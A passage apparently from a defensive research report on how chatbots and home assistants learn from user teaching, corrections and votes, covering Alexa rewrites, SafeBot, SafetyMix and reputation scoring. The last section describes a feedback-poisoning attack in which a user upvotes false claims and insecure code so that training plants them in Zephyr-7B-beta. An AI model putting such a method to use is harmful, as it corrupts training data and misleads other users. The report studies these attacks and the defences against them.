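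By the end, 72.9% of all the commands that builders had accepted used taught language, as did 85.9% of the last 10,000. Many of the definitions were abbreviations, such as "l" for "select left", while others described whole objects, such as a green monster or the back leg of a deer. The figures show that people will readily use a language their community has taught. They are weaker evidence about confirmation, because they include people using their own definitions, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many definitions were wrong.

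The researchers paid bonuses to people who wrote rules that others used, counting each such use as a citation. *Interactive language learning from two extremes*, a talk by Wang, Liang and colleagues on the same work, reports 1,113 cited rules, with a median of three citations and a mean of 46. About 60% of all the rules, then, apparently had no citations. If Voxelurn had required three uses before admitting a rule, only about a fifth of the rules would have qualified, and fewer still if the three uses had to come from different people. Use therefore provides plenty of evidence about popular phrases but almost none about the rest.

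Wang expected that enough users sharing one system would eventually teach it nearly every reasonable phrase, but after more than 60,000 commands it was still easy to think of one that failed. He counted 32 ways to arrange or shorten a request for a red cube of size 5, and Voxelurn treated them all as different.

The researchers describe no deliberate sabotage, which is unsurprising because the users had passed a test and could earn bonuses. The closest thing to misuse came from a builder who defined many concepts as single short words. The program learned a weight for each author, and this builder's was the most negative, so it ranked the builder's definitions lower without anyone having to report them, though a saboteur with a new account would start without a negative weight.

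The researchers forbade changes to the original language because of a more serious problem. When builders could redefine its words, "red" came to mean many different colours, and every phrase containing it became ambiguous. A home assistant could likewise block changes to its standard commands. Nobody could then teach it that "turn off the light in the kitchen" means to switch the light on, however many accounts agreed.

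### Alexa's corrections from rephrased requests

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Alexa learns from customers' attempts to get what they want, even though they don't intend to teach it anything. If Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and finds no such band, some customers try again with "play imagine dragons". When enough people do this, Alexa replaces the first request with the second for all customers before interpreting it. This replacement is called a rewrite.

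To find rewrites, the researchers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests that came within 45 seconds of each other. They marked a sequence as a failure if Alexa could not carry out the last request or the customer interrupted with something like "stop". They counted every other sequence as a success, taking the lack of an objection as approval. They did not want to ask customers to confirm rewrites, because the question itself would annoy them.

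They then combined the sequences into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current one. Suppose 100 customers say "play maj and dragons", which never succeeds. Next, 40 say "play imagine dragons", 20 say "play dragons", 10 say "play pop music" and 30 give up. Half of those who tried "play dragons" then say "play imagine dragons", and the other half give up, so 50 customers reach "play imagine dragons". If that request and "play pop music" each succeed 90% of the time, a customer who starts with "play maj and dragons" has a 45% chance of ending successfully with "play imagine dragons" and a 9% chance with "play pop music". The system therefore chooses "play imagine dragons".

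For many requests, the calculation uses a table, Q, of the probabilities of moving directly from each request to each other one. Each entry in the matrix (I − Q)<sup>−1</sup>, where I is the identity matrix, adds up the probabilities of all routes from one request to another, of any length. Multiplying an entry by the target request's own success rate gives figures like the 45% above. The system rewrites a request only if switching to another one is more likely to succeed than leaving it alone.

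A request can count as a success even if the customer did not get what they first asked for. The system learned to change "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such errors can arise when a request fails for a while and people settle for something similar. The system also changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs". In both cases customers may have been content with the result, but they had not agreed that the two requests meant the same thing.

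Several filters limited the damage. A rewrite needed a minimum number of customers and interactions, which was Alexa's closest equivalent to K, although the paper does not give the numbers. A separate program blocked a rewrite if requests failed significantly more often with it than without it, at a threshold of p = 0.01. The system updated its rewrites every day and used the most recent when two conflicted.

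The researchers checked 5,679 rewrites by hand and judged 93.4% to be accurate. In a live trial of more than two weeks, the failure rate fell by more than 30% compared with leaving the requests unchanged. Three months after release, 11.8 rewrites made things significantly better for every one that made them significantly worse, so about 8% of the rewrites with a clear effect were harmful, even after filtering. By the time of the paper, Alexa had used the system for over nine months.

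### A correction that hides its own evidence

The method had a flaw that appeared only once its corrections were in use. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "play theme", which Alexa often heard when people wanted the song "Team". After the system learned to rewrite it as "play team by lorde", customers got the right song and stopped rephrasing. But the system counted these successes as evidence that "play theme" needed no correction, so it dropped the rewrite. The failures then returned, and the cycle repeated.

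Crediting every outcome to the rewrite creates the opposite problem. If Alexa changes "play la da dee", which works, to "play lady", customers will complain or rephrase. The system may then treat "play la da dee" as faulty and look for another replacement.

To solve this, the researchers recorded what the customer asked for separately from what Alexa substituted. They compared customers whose request Alexa rewrote with customers whose request it left alone, and estimated the probability that rewriting gave better results. They also gave a rewrite less weight if people followed it with something that sounded like their original request. Over repeated retraining, the old model got worse while the new one improved. In a live trial of nearly six weeks, the new system had 22.7% to 31.2% fewer failures than the old one, depending on the language.

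The new model could still be slow to drop a popular rewrite that suddenly stopped working. The 2022 paper warns that it might take as much negative feedback to outweigh the earlier successes, and many customers would get poor results in the meantime. Suppose a rewrite has worked 9,000 times out of 10,000 and then starts failing every time. Its recorded success rate would fall to 50% only after another 8,000 failures. If the system looked only at the latest 100 uses, about 45 failures would be enough. The researchers suggest giving recent feedback more weight, and meanwhile rely on other checks that update more often.

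### When people use whatever comes first

A system that ranks lessons by use also affects which ones people use next. Voxelurn put well-supported meanings higher on its list and displayed the most cited definitions on a public leaderboard. Wang considered suggesting known phrases as people typed, but decided against it because he wanted them to invent more. Suggestions would have helped newcomers but made popularity a less reliable sign of quality.

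An experiment with an online music market shows how strong this effect can be. In *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers reversed the true popularity ranking of songs by unknown bands and let 12,207 people listen and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover if enough people choose it despite its low rank, giving others a reason to follow. The comparison with songs is loose, because a builder who wants a pine has a clearer reason to reject a palm than a listener has to reject a song.

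Suppose a home assistant lists two meanings of "kill the light", with the wrong one first. If 30% of users tap the first line without reading, and the rest choose wrongly one time in ten, the wrong meaning gets 37% of the choices. It will eventually lose the top place, as it would whenever fewer than about 44% of users tapped without reading. But under a rule that admits a meaning after three choices in a row, the wrong meaning has a 5.1% chance of being admitted, compared with 0.1% if everyone read the list. Shuffling the two lines would reduce the chance to 1.1%. The developer could shuffle them while a phrase is new, and later list the usual meaning first.

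A user's silence is weaker evidence than a choice from a list. If 60% of people say nothing when the wrong light comes on, a wrong label has a 21.6% chance of going three uses in a row without a complaint. Comparing complaint rates, as Amazon does, works better because it allows for people who never complain. If wrong actions draw complaints 40% of the time and right ones 5%, about 30 uses of each would give Amazon's test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If people complain about only 10% of wrong actions, the test would need about 640 of each. Alexa can collect that many for a popular song, but on a small service few household phrases would be used that often.

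Confirming a phrase by using it takes no extra effort for honest users or saboteurs. A saboteur can confirm his own phrase by repeating it without complaint, or discredit a correct one by saying "stop" when it works. Counting each account once would limit this but would not stop Sybil accounts. Because he chooses which phrases to use, the developer also loses the protection of choosing confirmers at random. Neither of Amazon's papers on rewrites reports a test with hostile customers.

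### Lessons that stay in one household

In 2020, Amazon introduced a separate way for customers to teach Alexa directly. If someone asks Alexa to set the living room light to "study mode", it can ask what that means, pick out "50% brightness" from the answer, set the light and remember the definition. Amazon Science's *New Alexa features* explains that the same phrase then works in other rooms, and that customers can tell Alexa to forget what they taught it. Amazon's *AI advances make Alexa more natural, conversational, and useful* (2020) states that definitions are "stored only for your account", so other customers can't use them.

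In *Interactive Teaching for Conversational AI*, Ping, Niu and colleagues (2020) describe the teaching system as an addition to Alexa's ordinary language software, which stays independent of any one user's meanings. They tested it on collected examples, including answers from people who were distracted or changed the subject. The best model found 96.8% of the definitions in their own set of answers. They did not test false definitions, which matter much less when they affect the person who supplied them.

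Keeping lessons private to the account that taught them removes most of the danger that the K-user rule addresses. A saboteur can disrupt only his own lights, and creating Sybil accounts does not help him because nobody else uses the lessons taught to them. An honest mistake also affects only the household that made it, although a child or a guest could still teach a shared account something the others do not want.

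The drawback is that each household has to start from scratch. If 10,000 households say "kill the light", each must teach it, whereas a shared system could learn it from one lesson and a few confirmations. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in their earlier block game, in which each player taught a private language and the system did not keep improving as more people joined. Little is lost with "study mode", because one household may want 50% brightness and another 80%, and a stranger's confirmation would not help either of them.

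A developer can combine private and shared scopes. To judge whether a rewrite helps, Alexa's 2022 rewriting model uses a customer's own history if there is enough of it, and everyone's history otherwise. A home assistant could keep each lesson private at first and check whether different households teach the same meaning. Such agreement would be better evidence than reuse, since none of the teachers would have seen the others' answers or a ranked list. But if no honest household had taught a phrase, someone with three accounts could easily fake agreement by supplying all the lessons. The assistant should therefore use matching private lessons only to decide which phrases to ask about, and let randomly chosen confirmers decide which meanings to admit.

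## SafeBot and SafetyMix: judging the teacher

A person who deliberately teaches a chatbot one false phrase will probably teach it others. Most of the methods described so far judge each taught example separately, so they make little use of this. Voxelurn was a partial exception, because it learned to rank an unhelpful builder's definitions lower. Two research projects rely more heavily on the teacher's record, and neither requires anyone to confirm a lesson first. SafeBot, a chatbot from Ariel University in Israel, deletes all of a user's lessons once other people have objected to enough of them. SafetyMix, a set of tests from Meta, measures how well a developer can find hostile users' contributions and discard them before training.

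### SafeBot's first four users

SafeBot makes conversation, so people teach it replies instead of actions. In *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018), a user can teach it, for example, to answer "I live inside this laptop" when someone asks where it lives. SafeBot can immediately use the new reply with everyone. If a later user responds to it with something like "Watch your language", SafeBot stops using the reply and moves it to a "malicious set". It then refuses to learn replies that resemble anything in that set. One person's objection can therefore block offensive replies that nobody has taught yet, which Liu and Mazumder's buffer cannot do.

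The trial had four participants. The first started with an empty SafeBot and taught it 15 ordinary commands. The second was told to make it rude and taught it 52 more, most of them offensive. One of the milder ones made it say "I live in hell". The third only chatted with SafeBot. She got several offensive replies and objected to them, which moved those replies to the malicious set. She enjoyed this and said she felt she had a mission. The fourth taught SafeBot many replies, including two offensive ones, as the researchers had asked. SafeBot caught one of the two and learned the other.

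Two attempts are far too few to estimate how often SafeBot would catch an offensive reply. As with Alexa's rewrites, somebody had to run into the bad lessons before the system could drop them. With K at 3, rejection at the second "no" and the error rates assumed earlier, the K-user rule would make about 13 of the 15 ordinary lessons available to everyone, and probably none of the other 52. But reaching those decisions would take about 170 answers, about 120 of them on the second participant's lessons. The assistant could avoid many of those questions if it stopped asking about a teacher's lessons once people had rejected several of them.

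The malicious set works better for insults than for wrong labels. An insult is usually offensive whatever the question, but Daniel's action, switching on the light, is wrong only for "kill the light". If the assistant put that action in a malicious set, it might refuse to learn that "wake up the lamp" means to switch the light on, so a home assistant would need to store the command and the action together.

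### People who object to everything

Chkroun and Azaria also worried about a saboteur who teaches nothing and tells SafeBot that all its replies are offensive. This user could erase what SafeBot had learned and would also fill the malicious set with harmless sentences, so SafeBot would refuse good lessons that resembled them. To limit the damage, the researchers marked a teacher as malicious only after users had flagged at least three of that teacher's replies. This protects a teacher from one mistaken complaint, but each flag can still remove a reply, and one persistent complainer could supply all three flags.

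False flags are common even without a campaign. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues asked paid reviewers to check 2,272 replies that users of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 had marked as inappropriate. The reviewers considered 45.8% of the replies good. Some of these flags were probably honest disagreements, but a bot that deleted a reply at the first objection from users like these would be wrong nearly half the time.

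In 2018, Facebook's manager for misinformation, Tessa Lyons, said that people sometimes reported a news story as false because they disagreed with it or wanted to hurt the publisher. Facebook therefore began scoring users' trustworthiness from zero to one, according to SCMP's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*. Lyons did not disclose the criteria. This worried privacy experts, as Morris (2018) reported in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are*, but publishing the criteria would have helped people cheat.

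*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way to calculate how much to trust each user's flags. Experts check a few stories, and the program compares their verdicts with what each user flagged. Suppose one story in five is fake. A flag from someone who is right 90% of the time raises the chance that a story is fake from 20% to 69%. A flag from someone who is wrong 90% of the time lowers it to 2.7%, so a consistent liar's flags are as informative as an honest person's. In simulations on a network of 4,039 Facebook users, the method worked even when most users were hostile. It might do worse against people who lied only about the stories they cared about, and it needs experts. A home assistant company could have employees check a small sample of lessons to estimate how much to trust each user.

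### A second trial, with 192 people

By 2021, SafeBot had stronger defences against false flags. In *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021), it keeps a count for each reply, adding 1 each time the reply is used without criticism and subtracting 10 for each criticism. It considers removing a reply only when the count reaches zero. A reply that 40 people have accepted without criticism therefore survives three criticisms in a row, while a new one can be removed after the first. As with Alexa, this makes a popular mistake hard to remove.

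SafeBot also adds to the malicious set only the first reply that each user flags. It deletes the others, up to ten per user, without adding them. If different users flag two of a teacher's replies, it deletes everything that teacher has taught, although another passage in the paper puts this threshold at three. Anyone who tries three times to teach something that resembles the malicious set can no longer teach. These rules limit what a single complainer can do, but two hostile accounts could still erase the work of a productive teacher whose replies are too new to have built up a count.

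SafeBot now measures similarity by converting each sentence into 512 numbers that represent its meaning. It finds the stored reply closest to a new one, and refuses the new reply if that match is in the malicious set. If nobody has flagged an insult, SafeBot can therefore accept similar ones, because their closest match will be among the accepted replies.

The researchers recruited 192 people through Mechanical Turk and invited them to be nasty if they liked. In the first phase, 93 people talked to a "reckless-bot" that learned replies but could not respond to objections, and they taught it 564 replies. The researchers then gave the same replies to SafeBot. In the second phase, 52 people talked to SafeBot and 47 to the reckless-bot, and they rated the bots on a seven-point scale.

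| Statement | SafeBot | Reckless-bot |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation was interesting | 5.40 | 4.79 |
| The conversation was enjoyable | 5.35 | 4.72 |
| The chatbot used offensive language | 2.11 | 1.74 |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The third, which favours the reckless-bot, is not. Chkroun and Azaria suggest that SafeBot's users paid more attention to offensive replies because they could discuss them with the bot. They also found that SafeBot's offensiveness ratings improved during the phase while the reckless-bot's got worse. This is only weak evidence that SafeBot was safer, partly because only 16 of the 192 participants accepted the invitation to be malicious. SafeBot's users correctly marked nine replies as offensive and five as irrelevant, and their flags led it to delete everything that two teachers had taught.

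The results also suggest that early lessons matter most. The first four participants taught 22 replies, which the bot went on to use 314 times, and it used later lessons much less. A saboteur can therefore do the most damage by arriving early, when no teacher has a record to be judged by. Although the paper is about smart homes, the experiment tested only conversation, so participants never had to deal with a device that did the wrong thing.

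### From SafeBot to SafetyMix

SafeBot can judge a teacher only after someone objects. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for hostile users, or trolls, by comparing what they taught with what everybody else taught. The researchers trained a program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using messages and labels from users. A troll might label an insult "safe", for example.

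The researchers built SafetyMix from 30,000 messages that paid workers had written and labelled. They divided these among artificial users, who contributed about ten each, and changed some of the trolls' labels. Each experiment had 200 training messages, enough for about 20 users, and half the users were trolls. An ordinary troll got 80% of his labels wrong, so about 40% of all the labels were wrong.

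To find bad labels without knowing the right ones, Ju and colleagues split the training data into parts. They set each part aside in turn, trained a model on the others, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part set aside. An example filter removes every label that differs from the model's prediction. A user filter removes everything from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. A combined filter first removes the worst users, then individual labels from the rest.

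A fourth method scores each label as αf + (1 − α)g, where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets how much the label itself counts. At α = 1, the user's other labels have no effect.

| Message | Leo's label | Model's probability of "unsafe" | *f* | *g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
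| 2 | Unsafe | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Unsafe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 5 | Safe | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Leo's first three labels differ from the model's, so the example filter removes them and keeps the other two. A user filter that allows up to 50% disagreement removes all five, because 60% of his labels differ from the model's. If the weighted score has to reach 0.5, only the fourth label stays. The fifth is plausible by itself, but Leo's record pulls its score below 0.5. A good record can also keep a label that the example filter would remove. If an honest user's other labels average 0.9, a label with an *f* of 0.3 scores 0.6 and stays.

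### Which trolls the filters caught

The next table gives the final model's error rate after each kind of filtering. Random guessing would give 50%. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the developer could identify every bad label.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Example | User | Combined | Weighted | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls present | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
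| Reversed 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| The same, on harder messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Labelled everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Labelled everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Chose 80% of labels at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Wrote subtle abuse and labelled it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

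Ju and colleagues conclude that methods which consider the user work best, but removing whole users was no better than the example filter against any of these trolls, and usually worse, because it discarded those users' correct labels along with the wrong ones. The combined filter did best because it could remove the worst users and judge everyone else's labels individually. Against ordinary trolls, it found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad.

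All four filters made things worse when the trolls wrote subtle abuse and labelled it safe. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of this kind, so the model had little basis for rejecting the trolls' labels. A home assistant would have the same problem with slang that only saboteurs had taught it. People who knew the slang could still recognise a wrong label, which is an important advantage of asking other users to confirm what the assistant is taught.

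### BlenderBot 3 and its users

Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3, which Meta had opened to adults in the United States. Three paid workers judged whether each message was good, and the majority decided. An existing safety classifier then scored the messages. For a range of settings, the researchers identified bad messages more accurately when they also considered the same person's other messages. Since these users had not labelled anything, the test could not show whether the methods catch false labels.

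*BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes training in large, successive batches, so Meta did not change the chatbot while people were talking to it. Like the unverified buffer, batch training leaves time to check lessons before they take effect, and the developer can consider everything a user has contributed. SafeBot has to select what to learn during the conversation, when it may have no information about the teacher.

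The follow-up by Xu, Ju and colleagues tested a user filter on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from BlenderBot 3's users. A model trained on all the votes agreed with paid reviewers 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose votes too often contradicted the model raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on only 22,928 labels from paid reviewers reached 88.8%, although the test favoured those labels because paid reviewers had also supplied its correct answers. Adding the filtered votes to those labels raised agreement to 89.2%.

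The gain may have been small partly because people who behave badly in conversation don't always vote badly. About 30% of the conversations were adversarial by the researchers' measure. Reviewers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked in those conversations, compared with 91.7% in ordinary ones. Discarding the votes of every user who behaved badly would therefore lose many useful votes. A home assistant should likewise judge people by what they teach it rather than by how they talk to it.

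### New accounts and patient attackers

Users take time to build a track record, so a program can easily misjudge a newcomer as unreliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated the reliability of 227 people who had compared chatbot replies. Their method infers the right answers from everyone's choices, then uses those answers to estimate each person's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The average reliability was 0.646 out of 1. Some people scored below 0.4, mainly because they had made too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

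One solution is to report how much evidence supports a score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) does this in Cairn, a system in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks) rate the tools and other agents they use. A newcomer gets a neutral score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero. One rating of zero lowers the score only to 0.458, because Cairn gives little weight to a single opinion. This is fairer to honest newcomers, but it also lets a saboteur regain a neutral score by opening another account. SafeBot would have the same problem. If it deletes a teacher's work after three flagged replies, somebody with 26 accounts could teach it 52 offensive replies, two from each, and other users would have to object to each one separately.

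A more patient saboteur could use one account to teach useful phrases until the account had a good reputation. *DynaTrust* (2026) studied a similar attack, in which a software agent mixed 20 harmful actions with ordinary ones over 100 turns. The agent's trust score dropped after attacks, partly recovered in between, and did not fall below the cut-off until turn 69. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which describes a memory shared by several agents, reports that trust in an agent fell by 72% after it behaved well and then began adding contradictory information. In Cairn's simulations, the system detected 95% of the agents that answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. Such scores can catch an attacker who keeps attacking, but a saboteur needs only one false lesson to unlock a front door.

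Giving less weight to old behaviour makes it harder for users to store up trust. Cairn halves the weight of a rating every three days, so after nine days, 50 good ratings count as about six. But this would be far too fast for household users. Someone who taught a home assistant one good phrase a month would always look like a newcomer, because after 30 days the previous lesson would have about a thousandth of its original weight.

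Ignoring people with low scores can also hide mistakes. When Cairn's simulated agents chose partners at random, they identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 accounts for both missed liars and false accusations, and 1 is perfect). When they chose only partners with good scores, F1 fell to 0.07 because they stopped gathering evidence about the rest. A developer should therefore keep checking a few lessons from distrusted teachers, so that an honest person who starts badly can recover. Cairn also became unreliable when hostile raters approached half the total, because honest ratings no longer outweighed theirs.

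### Whose judgment the records favour

Developers can use records to judge confirmers as well as teachers. The simplest way is to ignore people who often contradict themselves or others, but this may change the majority's verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people who rated harmful messages more consistently also tended to consider them more harmful. Excluding the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This doesn't show which verdicts were better, so a developer who filters confirmers for reliability may also be favouring one point of view.

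The records also let a company predict who will say yes. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used people's past judgments to decide who should rate which chatbot replies. The number of ratings per person and per reply stayed the same, and everyone answered honestly. In one experiment, the trained model marked 72.4% of new replies unsafe, compared with 15.6% when the assignments ignored past judgments. In other experiments, the difference was only about five to nine percentage points. A company that wanted its own phrases admitted could choose confirmers in the same way, and a rule that only counted confirmations would not reveal it. In a separate test with videos, the researchers reduced such steering by setting some assignments without regard to past judgments. Choosing confirmers at random would also ignore their past judgments.

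### Combining a record with confirmation

A teacher's record is most useful when the same troll teaches often, and using it places little burden on other users. Confirmation works from an account's first lesson, but on the quiet service described earlier it would delay a good phrase by about 120 days. SafeBot would use the phrase immediately.

The two methods can support each other, because each lesson that confirmers accept or reject adds to its teacher's record. Suppose 5% of teachers are hostile and always teach false lessons, while 10% of honest teachers' lessons are wrong. With K at 3 and rejection at the second "no", confirmers will reject about 19% of an honest teacher's lessons and 99% of a hostile one's. If they reject a new teacher's first lesson, the chance that the teacher is hostile rises from 5% to 21%. It rises to 58% after two rejections in a row and 88% after three. Chkroun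 and Azaria's limit of three is therefore a reasonable point to stop asking confirmers about a newcomer's lessons, though one in eight of the teachers stopped this way would be honest.

A fixed limit is much less fair to people who teach often. Under the same assumptions, an honest person who taught 20 phrases would have a 77% chance of at least three rejections. The assistant should therefore consider the share of lessons that confirmers reject, not just the number. It should also pause a teacher's other lessons for review instead of deleting those that people have already confirmed.

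The developer could also shorten the wait for teachers with a good record. If their lessons needed only one confirmation, the quiet service could accept a lesson in about 40 days. But a patient saboteur could build a good record too. If a single "no" was enough to reject a lesson, his false one would then have a 14.5% chance of passing instead of 0.3%. The shortcut therefore suits only commands that can do little harm.

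## Language models trained on users' votes

It is easy to ask other users to confirm a taught command, because it is one short phrase with one action. Chatbots built on large language models often learn from less specific feedback. Users can give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer uses these votes to train later versions of the model. A vote covers the whole answer, seldom includes a reason, and comes only from the person who asked the question.

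### How a vote changes the model

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a carpet and gives the answer a thumbs-up. The service stores the question, the answer and the vote, and the developer later trains the model on a large batch of these records. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, which it calculates from billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make answers people liked more probable and answers they disliked less probable.

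One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs two answers to the same question, one of them preferred. In the form that Huang and colleagues give, training tries to reduce this quantity:

−log σ( β log [π(a) / π₀(a)] − β log [π(b) / π₀(b)] )

Here *a* is the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β sets how much a change in probability counts. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, the quantity starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*. A related method, KTO, uses single votes instead of pairs, which suits thumbs-up buttons because people seldom vote on two answers to the same question.

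A developer can also train a second model to predict votes and use its predictions as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emojis that people attach to its chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers raised that share to 10% in a set of a million examples, then used the set to train a small language model to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart. The main model wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the one that scored best. Other reward models, based on paid reviewers' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without them.

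A vote slightly changes weights that the model uses for every answer, so a developer cannot remove its effect by deleting an entry, as they could with a seed command in CML. In Meta's method, a vote changes the weights indirectly, by changing the scores of answers the voter never saw. Even a developer who knows exactly which votes came from a saboteur generally has to retrain an earlier version of the model without them.

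### What one voter can do

Researchers have shown that limiting users to approving or rejecting a chatbot's answers gives little protection against sabotage. Their attacker, like any ordinary user, can write prompts and vote, but he cannot edit the answers or interfere with the training. He writes prompts that sometimes get the model to produce a false statement, then approves the answers that contain it. After training, the model is more likely to make that statement to people who ask normal questions.

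The researchers tried this on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, using KTO. They taught it about an invented African animal called a Wag, planted false financial news, such as an emergency rise in US interest rates, and made it more likely to write code with a security flaw. A few hundred votes were enough to have a measurable effect. In the coding test, the model's general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would probably have missed the damage.

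These were small experiments on one model, with a handful of false claims and a single type of coding flaw. In some of them, the attacker's votes made up 10% to 40% of the 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, a share that no one person could reach on a large service. The researchers also report an effect when ordinary feedback outnumbered the false votes by orders of magnitude. This is plausible because the effect may depend on the attacker's share of the votes on his subject. If no one else asks about Wags, 300 votes among a million are only 0.03% of the total but make up all the votes on Wags.

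The researchers mainly wanted to draw attention to the problem, and they contacted the major AI companies to help them deal with it. They acknowledge that companies may already filter out such votes, since few disclose how they use feedback.

### Applying the K-user rule to votes

Liu and Mazumder's rule would stop this attacker if a developer could apply it to votes. The adaptation below is this report's own reasoning, not a published design, and its figures are assumed. If the developer held each approved answer in a buffer until K other users had approved the same answer, almost nothing would leave the buffer, because a language model rarely gives two people the same answer word for word.

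The developer could instead have software split each answer into claims, match claims that mean the same thing, and count how many different users had approved each one. A lone saboteur would then fail, because the chatbot gives the false claim only when he asks for it. Other users hardly ever see it, so it never gets the K approvals it needs.

The rule would also block many honest answers. If only one message in 1,000 gets a positive reaction, as with Meta's hearts, a claim has to appear in about 3,000 messages to collect three. The capital of Australia might come up that often, but the opening hours of a village library would not, so the rule would mostly admit facts the model already knows. Long answers would be especially likely to fail. With K at 3, rejection at the second "no" and the error rates assumed earlier, a correct claim has an 89.7% chance of admission. If an answer contains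 ten such claims and they pass or fail independently, the chance that all ten pass is only 34%.

A thumbs-up is also poor evidence for any particular claim in a response, because a user may like a recipe without checking its remark about the history of nutmeg. And since users choose what to vote on, a saboteur with enough accounts can use each one to prompt the chatbot for the same false claim and approve it, supplying all K approvals.

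Showing the stored question and answer to K randomly chosen users would avoid most of these problems. The answer would no longer need to occur twice, and the saboteur's other accounts would seldom be among those asked. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so the developer would have to remove private details first, and some answers would make no sense without them. The confirmers would also need to know the subject. Many people could find out that there is no animal called a Wag, but a programmer in a hurry might approve insecure code because it runs.

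### Does agreement make better training data?

Meta has tested something close to a K of 3, using paid reviewers rather than users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three reviewers independently judged which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data and tested them on pairs where all three reviewers had agreed.

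| Training data | Accuracy when scoring each reply separately | Accuracy when comparing two replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.84% | 67.08% |
| Only pairs with unanimous agreement | 70.86% | 72.87% |
| Every pair, with one reviewer's choice picked at random | 70.96% | 72.50% |
| Every pair, with all three choices, even if they conflict | 70.59% | 72.08% |

Using one randomly picked opinion per pair worked about as well as requiring unanimity, and would take a third as many opinions. Scattered honest mistakes tend to cancel out in a large set of training data, whereas a single wrong lesson in a home assistant's list can turn on somebody's light by mistake. None of the reviewers was trying to mislead the model. A saboteur's votes would not cancel out, because they would all push the model in the same direction. Nie and colleagues also caution that facts may need stricter agreement than a question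 of taste like engagement.

Agreement among reviewers was much more useful for testing than for training. When the researchers used test pairs labelled by one random reviewer, the trained models looked hardly better than the untrained one (between 58.94% and 60.18%, against 59.01%, for the models that scored replies separately). A developer with few confirmers might therefore do best to use them for a small, reliable test set, much as reCAPTCHA was strictest about its control words.

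Instead of discarding disputed examples, a developer can give them less weight. Huang and colleagues do this after estimating how reliable each reviewer is. For each pair of answers, they add up the reliability of the reviewers on each side and convert the totals into shares, *p* and 1 − *p*. They then calculate an agreement score:

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The score, s, is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the sides are equal. The pair's weight in training is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where tanh is a function that levels off as its input grows and λ is a setting. If λ is 1 and five equally reliable reviewers judge a pair, a 5–0 vote gives it a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gives it 0.51. The model learns from both pairs, but the first counts about 1.7 times as much. A K-user rule might have excluded the second pair.

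The best results came with Qwen2.5-7B and a training method called SimPO. The share of its answers that beat those of an older GPT-4 model rose from 69.07% to 85.36%, or from 73.09% to 80.05% after correcting for the advantage of longer answers. The largest gain was on a harder set of questions, where a Llama model's win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. Ordinary SimPO training had made that model much worse, and the improved score was still below the 36.9% it had reached before any of this training. Most of the other gains were much smaller. With DPO and a Llama model, the win rate on the harder questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while two of the Qwen results on that set fell slightly. In a test of the method's parts, estimating reliability helped more than weighting by agreement. With it, the program dropped 29% of the pairs in one collection as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote.

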